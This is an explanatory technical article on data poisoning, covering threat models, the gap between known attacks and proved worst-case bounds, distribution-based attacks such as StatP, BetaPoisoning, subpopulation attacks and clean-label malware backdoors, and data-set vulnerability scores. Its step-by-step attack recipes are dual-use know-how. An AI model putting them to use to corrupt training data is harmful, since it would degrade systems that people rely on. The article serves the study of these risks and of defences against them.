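# Data poisoning risk: empirical estimates from feature distributions and worst-case guarantees

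## What data poisoning is and how its danger is measured

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The model learns its rules from examples, so whoever controls some of the examples has some control over the rules. Showing that the danger exists is easier than measuring it. A researcher can run an attack and record the damage, which shows that at least this much harm is possible, or can try to prove a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. The two figures are often far apart.

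Most work on poisoning concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from a training set of examples with known answers. Each example consists of features, the input values the model uses to make predictions, and a label, the correct answer. For a spam filter, each example is an email, the features might record which words it contains, and the label is "spam" or "not spam". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the loss, a measure of error on the training set. But the filter's owner cares about the test error, which is the share of new emails, not in the training set, that the filter misclassifies.

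Users supply many of a spam filter's labels. When someone marks a message as "not spam", the message can become a training example for the filter, and spammers can do the same with their own messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described advanced spammer groups reporting massive amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate mail, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were trying to shift the filter's boundary between good and bad mail.

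An attacker may need to control only a small share of the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, describes their method. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to reject legitimate mail. A more focused version kept specific emails from reaching the victim.

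Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents they list all involve systems that kept training on incoming data: Gmail's spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was shut down in less than a day.

### The threat model

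A figure for the danger of data poisoning means little without a threat model, an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Poisoning attacks can be grouped by their goal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main types with a street-sign classifier. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise overall error by shifting the classifier's decision boundary, so that stop signs in general are classified as speed limits. A targeted attack aims to misclassify a chosen input, such as one particular stop sign, while the rest are still classified correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to associate the patch with the label, so it works normally on clean images but errs when the patch appears. A backdoor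 attacker therefore has to tamper with inputs at test time as well as with the training data. A subpopulation attack falls between the indiscriminate and targeted types, and aims to cause errors across a whole group of similar inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples it needs is proportional to the size of the group.

The same categories apply to foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also separates broad degradation from backdoors.

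The measure of harm depends on the attacker's goal. For an indiscriminate attack, the natural measure is the rise in test error. Targeted and backdoor attacks barely affect test error, so researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. Test error is even less informative about these attacks in large neural networks. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

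An attacker's capability covers the kind and amount of change they can make to the training data. The attacker may insert, delete, or replace examples, flip their labels, or perturb their features slightly. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels because human experts or an automated tool assign them afterwards. The poisoning budget limits how many examples the attacker may alter, as a count or a fraction. A fraction needs a stated base, because five points added to 100 are 5% of the clean data but 4.8% of the data the model trains on.

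The constraint set specifies which poisoned points are permitted, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and so limits how harmful each point can be, which a budget alone does not. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common arrangements. In one, the attacker may change the features and labels of up to n examples, each by no more than a set distance. In the other, the attacker may replace up to n examples with arbitrary points from a bounded region. Budgets under the two are not comparable. Some clean-label attacks on neural networks change a large part of the training set by amounts too small to see, and Cinà and colleagues doubt that many real attackers control that much data.

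Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for studying worst cases, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes it. A black-box attacker lacks the victim's parameters or exact training set. Many such attackers collect a substitute data set, train a substitute model on it, craft poison against that model and hope that the poison also works on the real one. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while Vassilev and colleagues call it "grey-box", so a list of what the attacker has is more useful than the label. An attacker with very little knowledge may have only statistics of the feature distribution, meaning how the input values are spread, overall or within each class.

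### The attacker's optimisation problem

With a threat model fixed, the attacker's task has a precise form. Write D for the clean training set and D′ for a poisoned version that the budget and constraint set allow. Write L for the loss that the victim minimises and J for the harm that the attacker wants. The problem then has two levels:

- Outer level (attacker): choose the allowed D′ that makes J(θ′) as large as possible.
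- Inner level (victim): θ′ is the set of parameters θ that minimises L(D′, θ).

The attacker acts first, but the harm occurs only after the victim retrains the model. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker's objective J might be the model's loss on held-out clean examples. In a targeted attack, J is higher when the model makes the desired error on the chosen input, and it usually includes a term that keeps accuracy high on other inputs so that nobody notices the attack.

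The first obstacle to solving the attacker's problem is that J depends on the poison only through training, so the attacker has to train a model on each candidate D′ to find its exact effect. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to flip six. Finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a manageable time as the data grow. Cinà and colleagues add that random flips can be far less effective than the best ones. Sosnin and colleagues ran a modern solver on the problem for a simple model with 100 training points, and within an hour it could prove an attack optimal only for fewer than six flips.

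When poisoned points have continuous features, the attacker can calculate how the trained parameters would respond to a small movement of a point, move the point in the direction that increases harm, and repeat. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2012 against support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. The slope of the loss is zero at the trained parameters, so when a poisoned point moves, the parameters must shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Biggio and colleagues used this condition to calculate the shift. The calculation requires a great deal of computation for a neural network with millions of parameters. Later methods instead trace the training steps backwards, which takes less computation but assumes a sufficiently smooth objective.

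Even when the search is computationally feasible, it may miss the most damaging attack. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, is among the best-behaved classifiers, and with a standard penalty on large weights the inner problem has exactly one solution. But the combined problem is non-convex, so it can have many local maxima, and an attacker who finds one cannot be sure it is the highest. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, trace the difficulty to terms that multiply the poison's features by weights that themselves depend on the poison. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that difficulties like these have made heuristic attacks attractive. Such attacks are fast and sometimes very damaging, but they are not guaranteed to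 be the best available.

### The attack, the worst case and the proved bound

Three quantities keep the resulting claims apart. For one fixed threat model, including one fixed measure of harm, let

- A be the harm that a particular attack causes,
- W be the worst-case risk, the greatest harm that any allowed attack can cause,
- U be an upper bound on that harm which somebody has proved.

Then A ≤ W ≤ U. The first inequality holds because W is the maximum over a set of attacks that includes this one, and the second holds by the proof of U. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. A proof of U is called a certificate, and exactly what it guarantees depends on the threat model.

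W does not depend on what the attacker knows. Knowing less makes the worst poison harder to find, but that poison would do the same damage if someone submitted it.

A very small learner shows all three quantities at once. It takes 100 numbers between 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5, and outputs their average. The attacker may insert five more numbers from the same range and wants to push the average up. The inner problem needs no computer here, since the average is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. If the five inserted numbers have mean p, the output moves by

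5 × (p − 0.5) / 105.

If the attacker draws the five points at random from the clean distribution, p averages 0.5 and the shift averages 0. In a single attempt, the shift is typically about 0.006 if the clean values are spread evenly over the range, and it is as likely to be downwards as upwards. An evaluator who ran only this attack many times would report an average harm of zero. But an attacker who knows only the permitted range can place all five points at 1. The shift is then 2.5/105, or 0.0238, which is the true maximum, W, because p cannot exceed 1.

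A defender can prove an upper bound on the shift without using the clean mean. The inserted mean and the clean mean both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the shift is at most 5/105, or 0.0476. This bound is valid but twice the real worst case, because it doesn't use the clean mean. If the clean mean had been 0, the bound would have been exact.

Each of these figures holds only for its threat model. Suppose the clean values are 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and the attacker can now replace five numbers instead of only inserting five. Replacing the five smallest with 1s moves the average by 0.0488, more than the upper bound of 0.0476, which covered only insertion. Deleting the five smallest moves it by 0.025. Without the constraint set, the worst case is infinite, because one enormous number can move the average any distance. Some anomaly detectors in security software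 use this kind of average, comparing new observations with the centre of past ones, and Vassilev and colleagues list these detectors among the systems for which researchers have designed poisoning attacks.

For a real classifier, W is usually unknown, but it can be bounded within an interval. Costa and colleagues computed such intervals for logistic regression on eight data sets. One was Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails, and they trained on about 1,380 of them. The attacker added 69 poisoned emails, 5% of the clean training set, whose labels were fixed in advance but whose features could each take any value in their scaled range. They measured harm as the total loss on the clean training emails. The best attack they found caused a loss of 913. A formula that requires no optimisation gave an upper bound of 1,004, and an hour of computation lowered the bound to 967, subject to a small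 numerical restriction that the solver needed. The worst-case harm on Spambase is therefore at most 6% higher than the harm from the best known attack.

That interval is for loss, and other measures of harm can behave differently on the same data. When Costa and colleagues ran a quicker attack on five random splits of Spambase, test accuracy fell by 26 percentage points at the 5% budget and by 27 at 20%, while the loss rose from about 908 to 998. Someone who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss most of the effect of the extra poison.

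Some intervals are wider. On a set of breast-cancer records, again at a 5% budget, the best attack found caused a loss of 45.6, while the upper bound was 73.8, or 62% higher. Either much stronger attacks exist or the bound is loose. Costa and colleagues made 128 one-hour runs across their data sets, budgets and solver settings, and none closed the gap between attack and bound.

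## Attacks that need only the distribution of the features

Few real attackers have the victim's training set or parameters, but an attacker who knows the distribution the training examples came from can often guess which points would change the model most. This is because a trained model depends largely on that distribution, and two large samples from it usually produce similar models. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov gave their attacker the training data, but they called that assumption generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution.

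The attacker in the dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter knew almost nothing except the distribution of words in the victim's email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) represented that knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. The attacker wants to raise that email's expected spam score. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message does not change the scores of other words and never lowers the next email's expected score, so the best attack message contains every word that might appear. This is a whole dictionary if the attacker knows only the victim's language, or the words of a single email if the attacker knows exactly which one to block.

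Nelson and colleagues compared two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. The Usenet list was shorter but made the spam filter misclassify significantly more legitimate mail, because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. When the Usenet attack emails made up only 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

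### Poisoning a regression with a mean and a covariance

Ten years later, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, built an attack on linear regression that uses summary statistics of the features. Linear regression predicts a number, the response, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the predicted and true responses. Most of the experiments used ridge and LASSO regression, two variants that also penalise large weights. All features and responses were scaled to between 0 and 1, and the attacker could give a poisoned point any feature values and any response in that range.

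The attack, called StatP, grew out of an analysis of the usual gradient search. Suppose the attacker wants the poisoned model's predictions to differ as much as possible from the clean model's, on average over n training points. Write f₀(x) for the clean model's prediction at x and f(x) for the poisoned model's. For a poisoned point with features x and response y, the slope of the harm with respect to y is

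(2/n) × (f(x) − f₀(x)).

If the poisoned model already predicts a higher value at x than the clean model does, raising y increases the harm, and the search keeps raising y until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues also observed that the most effective poisoned points have features near the corners of the feature space, where every feature is 0 or 1. An attacker can skip the search and go straight to the edges:

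1. Estimate the mean of each feature and the covariance, which records how the features vary together.
2. Draw points from a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Query the model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger loss.

If the model predicts 0.3, for example, the attacker sets the response to 1, which gives a squared error of 0.49, rather than to 0, which would give 0.09. The rounding in step 3 keeps some of the shape of the data. A feature with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2 rounds to 1 in about 84% of draws, and strongly correlated features tend to round in related ways. But rounding also more than triples that feature's variance. Jagielski and colleagues describe StatP's poison as similar in distribution to the training data, which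 is truer of the points drawn in step 2 than of the rounded points the attacker submits.

An attacker using StatP needs answers to queries as well as knowledge of the feature distribution, but does not need to know the regression algorithm, its parameters or the training set.

Jagielski and colleagues compared StatP with OptP, a gradient search that moves the features of each poisoned point and usually its response as well. They used three data sets, with models that predicted patients' doses of warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots), interest rates on loans from the website Lending Club, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each data set, used a third of them for training, and varied the poison from 4% to 20% of the training set. The comparison favored OptP, because they tried several versions of it and used the one that performed best for each data set and type of regression.

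OptP usually did more damage than StatP. At most, it raised the MSE by a factor of 155.7 over the clean model. On the warfarin data, with LASSO and 20% poison, it changed the median patient's dose by 139%. But StatP performed about as well as OptP with ridge regression on the health and loan data, two of the six combinations of data set and regression. On the loan data with LASSO, StatP did 11% more damage than OptP, so OptP had not found the worst case there.

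The difference in running time was much larger. On the house data, OptP took about 337 seconds for ridge and 408 for LASSO, while StatP produced the same number of points in about a tenth of a second. On the loan data, OptP took an average of 160 seconds for LASSO, while StatP took about a hundredth of a second.

Other results in the same paper help explain why such a crude method came so close. One version of the gradient search changed only the features and left each response at its starting value. On the house data, with LASSO and 20% poison, this version reached an MSE of 0.054 when each response started at 1 − y, where y is the true value, and 0.172 when 1 − y was rounded to 0 or 1. Letting the search adjust the responses as well left the MSE at 0.172. Much of the harm therefore came from setting the response to 0 or 1, which StatP does with one query per point. A version of the gradient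 search that maximised error on held-out records still did more harm, with an MSE of 0.369.

Jagielski and colleagues then tested an attacker with no access to the victim's records. They crafted poison from a substitute training set, added it to the real one, and divided the resulting MSE by the MSE from poison crafted with the real data. For StatP, the six ratios ranged from 0.886 to 1.110, as expected, because the mean and covariance change little from one sample to another. The ratios for OptP were more erratic. On the house data, the ratio was 0.479 against ridge regression but 1.779 against LASSO. Poison made with less knowledge can do more damage because OptP can stop at a local maximum, and because it maximises error on the training or validation records, while the reported MSE is for the test set.

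Later researchers built mainly on the optimisation attack. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack called Nopt and a rival to TRIM, the defence from the 2018 paper. They used the same three data sets plus one on bicycle hire. At 20% poison, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 optimisation attack in all 16 combinations of data set and regression type. For ordinary regression on the bicycle data, for example, the MSE was 0.16 instead of 0.04. The results are not fully comparable, however, because Nopt maximises the loss over the clean and poisoned points together, whereas the earlier attack maximises the loss on clean points.

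### Wrong labels where a class is densest

An attacker can pair a point with an extreme response in regression, but can only choose from a short list of labels in classification, so more depends on where the mislabelled point sits. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) proposed BetaPoisoning, an attack that puts the point where the class under attack is densest.

The targets are linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Such a classifier can't isolate a cluster of mislabelled points in the middle of a class. It must either misclassify many of the clean points nearby or incur a large loss on the cluster, so training shifts the boundary to balance the two.

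To find the dense region, the attacker needs a sample of clean points from the target class. Call them x₁ to xₘ. The attacker scores a candidate point x with a kernel density estimate:

P(x) = (1/m) × Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h).

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the candidate and a clean point, and h is the average distance between pairs of clean points. A clean point adds almost 1 to the sum if it is very close to x and almost nothing if it is far away, so the score is highest where clean points are most densely packed.

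An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and adjusting each one separately would be slow. BetaPoisoning instead picks a few images of the target class at random, called prototypes, and builds the poisoned image as a weighted mixture of them:

x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ.

The attacker then adjusts only the weights β, increasing the density until it stops rising, clips the pixels to the permitted range, and labels the image as another class. Fifteen prototypes were sufficient for MNIST, and 30 worked best for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The attacker never has to retrain a model or see the victim's training set.

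Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that separate two classes. The MNIST classifiers were trained on 400 images to distinguish 4s from 0s or 9s from 8s, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers on 300 images to distinguish frogs or horses from ships. The attacker had a separate sample of 1,000 MNIST or 500 CIFAR-10 images. The target classifiers were support vector machines and logistic regression, each with a stronger and a weaker penalty on large weights. For comparison, the researchers ran random label flips and white-box gradient attacks, including Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on support vector machines.

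On both data sets, BetaPoisoning lowered test accuracy about as much as the white-box attacks did, and sometimes more when the penalty was weaker. It was also much faster, producing 100 poisoned MNIST images (20% of the training set) in about 11 seconds, compared with 123 to 460 seconds for the white-box attacks. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, BetaPoisoning made 75 images in under 9 seconds, while the white-box attack needed between 1.8 and 4.9 hours. The choice of CIFAR-10 pairs may have favored BetaPoisoning, because they were the two that clean classifiers separated most accurately, and the attack works by disrupting a clear separation.

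Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the densest region is not the most harmful place for a poisoned point. They mapped the harm such a point would do at each position in a plane containing two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The most harmful position was in a corner of the map, far from the dense region that BetaPoisoning selects. They call their choice of the dense region counter-intuitive, but it still performed well. Matching the white-box attacks is therefore weak evidence that an attack is close to the worst case.

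The later paper *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* cites a study by Kara and colleagues that found the attack effective against linear models, but it also shows that the poisoned points are easy to spot. The attack moves every point towards the same peak of density, so the points form a tight cluster near the mean of the target class. One defence removes examples whose average distance to the nearest 10% of the data is unusually small. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it removed all the poisoned examples and no clean ones. An attacker who knew about the filter could spread the points out, but they would then lie in somewhat less dense regions.

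### Clusters and common feature values

An attacker can also use the feature distribution to choose which group to harm in a subpopulation attack. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) proposed two methods for this in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. FeatureMatch selects examples that share listed attributes, such as education, race and gender in census records. ClusterMatch doesn't need a list of attributes. It uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the attacker's data into groups, usually 100, and the attacker picks one. With either method, the simplest attack is to take examples from the chosen group and submit them all with the same wrong label.

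The attacker in this study could not see the victim's training examples or parameters, but had separate data from the same distribution. For CIFAR-10, the attacker had 25,000 images, as many as the victim trained on. The attacker also knew the architecture of the victim's neural network and could train a similar network.

ClusterMatch worked much better when it clustered a learned representation of the images instead of their raw pixels. The learned representation was the values in the last layer of the attacker's own network, which describe each image in terms useful for classifying it. Against a small network, with as many poisoned images as the group had members, clustering raw pixels raised the error in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 18.7 percentage points, while clustering the learned representation raised it by 32.7 points. Error outside those groups rose by only about 1.4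 points.

The same attack raised error in the five worst-hit groups by 61.6 points on VGG-16, a larger network already trained on other images. The increase fell to 15.7 points when the attacker formed the groups with a different network, ResNet-50. The attack's strength on VGG-16 therefore depended much more on knowing how the victim represented images than on knowing the distribution of the images.

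These figures also come from the groups where the attack turned out to work best. An attacker who had to choose one group in advance would do less well on average, unless they could predict which groups were vulnerable. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also examined why groups differ. FeatureMatch, which needs only the recorded attributes on census data, raised error there by an average of 19.5 points in the five worst-hit groups when the poisoned records outnumbered the group's own members two to one. ClusterMatch reached 36.7 points on the same data.

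Some attacks instead rely entirely on learned representations. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker alters a training image until a neural network represents it almost identically to a chosen target image, although the two still look different to a person. The victim's model then tends to give the target the training image's label. The survey by Cinà and colleagues describes the setting where many of these attacks apply, in which the victim downloads a pretrained network, keeps it as a fixed feature extractor, and trains only a final classifier on top. An attacker who has the same extractor can check the collision directly. If the victim uses a different extractor, the two images may no longer collide, even if the attacker knows the distribution of the raw pixels well.

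Malware classifiers fall somewhere in between, because an attacker can also compute most of their features from a file. Security companies train these classifiers on programs from platforms where anybody can submit files and antivirus engines supply the labels. The attacker can't choose the labels, so a backdoor attack has to be clean-label, with the trigger planted in harmless programs. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used particular values of a few features as the trigger, which the attacker later adds to malware.

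To build the trigger, Severi and colleagues combined the frequency of feature values with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature value pushes a model's decision towards "malicious" or "harmless". After finding influential features, the attacker can choose their rarest values, so that few clean files contradict the poison. The attacker can instead choose values that are common in harmless files, which makes the poison harder to notice, but more clean files then contradict it.

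The attack was tested on EMBER, a data set with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each described by 2,351 features. An attacker with full access put an eight-feature trigger into 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training set. A classifier made of decision trees had previously detected all the malware used in the test, but it detected less than 3% when the trigger was added to that malware. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

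Weaker attackers did less but still substantial damage. An attacker who computed a 16-feature trigger from a substitute neural network reduced detection by about 82 points, again with 1% poison. The researchers also built a tool that changes real Windows programs without breaking them, but it could reliably set only 17 features. An attacker who could set only those features and only query the classifier reduced detection to 44.6%. One restricted to the same features, a substitute model and a fifth of the training data reduced detection by about 11 points with 1% poison and about 40 points with 4%. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) extended this work with a selective backdoor for malware classifiers.

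### What a "black-box" attacker still knows

Researchers use "black-box" for several of these situations. In the 2018 regression paper, a black-box attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm and has a substitute data set, but lacks the training set and the trained parameters. Wen and colleagues say this setting was mislabelled and call it "grey-box". For them, a black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Their definition of grey-box is unclear, because they first state that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and a few lines later that the attacker has no information about it.

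The survey by Cinà and colleagues distinguishes transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute model, from query attacks, which use the real model's outputs to refine the poison. Most black-box poisoning attacks are transfer attacks. StatP fits neither category well because it queries the real model, but only to choose the poison points' responses.

The table lists what each attacker has, whether or not the original paper used the term "black-box".

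| Attack | What the attacker knows about the data | What the attacker knows about the model | Queries to the victim's model | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack | The victim's language, or word frequencies from similar text | That the filter learns from words and will train on the attack emails as spam | None | The victim's emails and the filter's learned word scores |
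| StatP | Estimated mean and covariance, and the permitted range | That it is a regression using these features | One prediction for each poisoned point | The exact algorithm, the parameters and the training set |
| OptP with substitute data | A substitute training set | The features and the learning algorithm | None | The real training set and the parameters |
| BetaPoisoning | A labelled sample from the same distribution | That it is a linear classifier, the only kind tested | None | The training set and the parameters |
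| ClusterMatch | A separate sample from the same distribution | The loss function and, except in one test, the architecture | None | The training set and the parameters |
| Malware backdoor, "black-box" version | The features and the training data | Only its outputs | Many, to compute the SHAP values | The architecture and the parameters |

The last row shows how much the meanings differ. The "black-box" malware attacker has the victim's training data, which the "black-box" attacker in the regression study lacks. A success rate for one is therefore weak evidence about the other, even at the same poisoning budget.

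All these attackers have good information about the distribution, and in most of the experiments it was unusually good. The researchers generally split one data set between attacker and victim, so the two samples differed only by chance. A real attacker would often have to collect data elsewhere, from different hospitals, lenders or cameras. The 2008 spam study is the exception. Its word lists came from a dictionary and from newsgroups, while the victim's mail came from a separate collection of emails. The newsgroup list, which was closer to real email, did more damage than the dictionary. How much a similar mismatch would weaken StatP or BetaPoisoning is an open question.

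## Predicting vulnerability from clean data without an attack

At the same poisoning budget, known attacks ruin classifiers on some data sets and barely affect others. The damage also varies between groups within a data set and between single inputs. An owner who could predict these differences from clean data would know where to look first, without crafting any poison. Researchers have proposed vulnerability scores for data sets, groups and single inputs. The main evidence for most of these scores is that they have correlated with the success of known attacks, while the theorems behind them prove narrower claims.

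### Data sets

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied why indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers work much better on some data sets than on others. They used seven two-class data sets. Three were pairs of MNIST digits, and the others were Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), Enron (spam and ordinary email), a filtered version of Enron, and Adult (census records, to predict whether a person earns over $50,000). The attacker knew the training data and could insert poison equal to 3% of it. Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks and recorded the highest error that any of them caused. The table gives their results for support vector machines, and its last two columns are the scores they propose.

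| Data set | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The Dogfish figure is the least certain, and elsewhere the paper puts it at about 9 points. The attacker could see the test images, and on this small data set the poison overfitted to them. At 3% poison, the classifier misclassified 31.8% of the clean test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images, so Suya and colleagues took both error rates into account.

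Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. The Adult data set has by far the highest clean error but is hard to poison. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails nearest the classifier's boundary, which cut the clean error to almost nothing but left the data set as vulnerable as before.

Their scores use the fact that a linear classifier's prediction depends only on a weighted sum of the features, written w·x for weights w and features x. Each example therefore reduces to one number, its position along the classifier's direction. Three quantities describe those positions:

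- Separation is the distance between the average of w·x in one class and its average in the other.
- Spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes: √(p₁ × V₁ + p₂ × V₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the classes' shares of the data and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of w·x inside them.
- Size is the largest value of w·x that the constraint set allows, minus the smallest.

If the classes are far apart, the boundary can move a long way before it crosses many examples. If the spread is large, more examples lie close to the boundary and a small shift misclassifies them. A wider permitted range lets mislabelled points lie further on the wrong side of the boundary, where they pull on it harder. Multiplying every weight by ten would multiply all three quantities by ten without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare ratios. The permitted range is about four times as wide as the gap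 between the class averages on MNIST 1–7 and about a hundred times as wide on Enron.

Low ratios generally go with high added error, but neither ratio alone is enough to predict it. Dogfish has a higher separation-to-spread ratio than MNIST 4–9 but still has more added error, perhaps because its constraint set is larger relative to the separation.

Adult's score also depends on Suya and colleagues' decision to compute the ratios only on test examples that the clean classifier gets right. They did this because poison cannot add an error that is already there. On all the test examples, Adult's separation-to-spread ratio drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Their reasoning is sensible, but with only seven data sets, two of them nearly identical, this choice affects how strong the correlation looks.

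An experiment that changed one quantity at a time gives stronger evidence about size. Suya and colleagues raised the maximum pixel value in poisoned MNIST 1–7 images from 1 to 10. Real images cannot have such values, but the change left the clean data, the clean classifier and the separation-to-spread ratio the same. The added error rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. On Enron, a filter that removed extreme emails raised the separation-to-size ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 and reduced the added error to 25.6 points. The evidence on separation is weaker because the experiment lowered both ratios together. It replaced easy digits with copies of digits near the boundary, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points.

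### The Gaussian result and the general bound

Suya and colleagues worked out the exact worst case for one simple kind of data. The data have a single feature and two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of the same width σ. The attacker can place poison anywhere between −u and u, with either label, and the midpoint between the classes must lie within that range, at least 1 from either end. The victim has unlimited data and minimises the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines. The victim's single weight can only be 1 or −1, so training determines where the boundary lies and which class is on each side.

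Under these assumptions, the attacker can always do the greatest possible harm by putting all the poison at the two ends of the range with the wrong labels. Write m for the distance between the class averages and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The clean error is Φ(−m/2σ). The poison then has one of two effects:

- If it outweighs the clean data, the weight flips sign and the error becomes Φ(m/2σ), which is 1 minus the clean error.
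- Otherwise the boundary moves by some distance s, which depends on the poisoning budget, and the error becomes ½Φ((2s − m)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − m)/2σ).

Suppose the class averages are −2 and 2, σ is 1 and the budget is 3%. The clean error is 2.28%, and the best attack moves the boundary by about 0.12, raising the error only to 2.36%. But once u reaches about 96, the same budget can flip the classifier, and the error jumps to 97.7%. With class averages of −1 and 1, a u of about 53 is enough. The classifier is therefore safer when the classes are farther apart and the constraint set is smaller. The error jumps suddenly partly because the weight is fixed. In simulations that let the weight take any value, extreme poison shrank the weight and the error grew gradually with u.

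For other distributions, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper bound:

error after the worst attack ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(size).

Here ε is the budget as a fraction of the clean data, "clean loss" is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, and ℓ(size) is the loss on a point that lies on the wrong side of the boundary by the full width of the constraint set. For the hinge loss, ℓ(size) is 1 + size. Training on poisoned data finds the classifier that minimizes the average loss on the clean data plus ε times the average loss on the poisoned points. The clean classifier is one of the candidates, so this minimum is at most the clean classifier's own sum. If the clean classifier's boundary runs through the permitted region, no poisoned point can be on the wrong side by more than the full width, so its loss on each poisoned point is at most ℓ(size). If every mistake has a loss of at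 least 1, the error rate cannot exceed the average loss.

The bound applies to linear classifiers whose loss is convex and never falls as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Size appears directly in the bound, but only an informal argument links the bound to separation and spread, namely that well-separated classes tend to have a low clean loss.

In practice the bound is loose. Suya and colleagues searched for the classifier that minimized it and got a bound of 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best attack reached an error of 3.6%. For Dogfish, the bound was 34.9% and the best attack reached 8.7%. Even these bounds hold only if training and test error are about the same. The evidence that MNIST 1–7 is robust therefore comes from the failure of known attacks.

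### Applying the scores to learned features

When an image classifier consists of a linear classifier on top of a feature extractor, researchers can compute the same scores on the extracted features. Suya and colleagues did this for the trucks and ships in CIFAR-10, using a small network and several versions of a larger one, ResNet-18, saved at different stages of training. They assumed the victim discards any input whose features fall outside the range seen in clean data. Better extractors separated the two classes more, and poisoning added less error. The added error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio.

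Those extractors' training data included trucks and ships. When the researchers removed both classes, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for the ratio of separation to spread and −0.90 for the ratio of separation to size.

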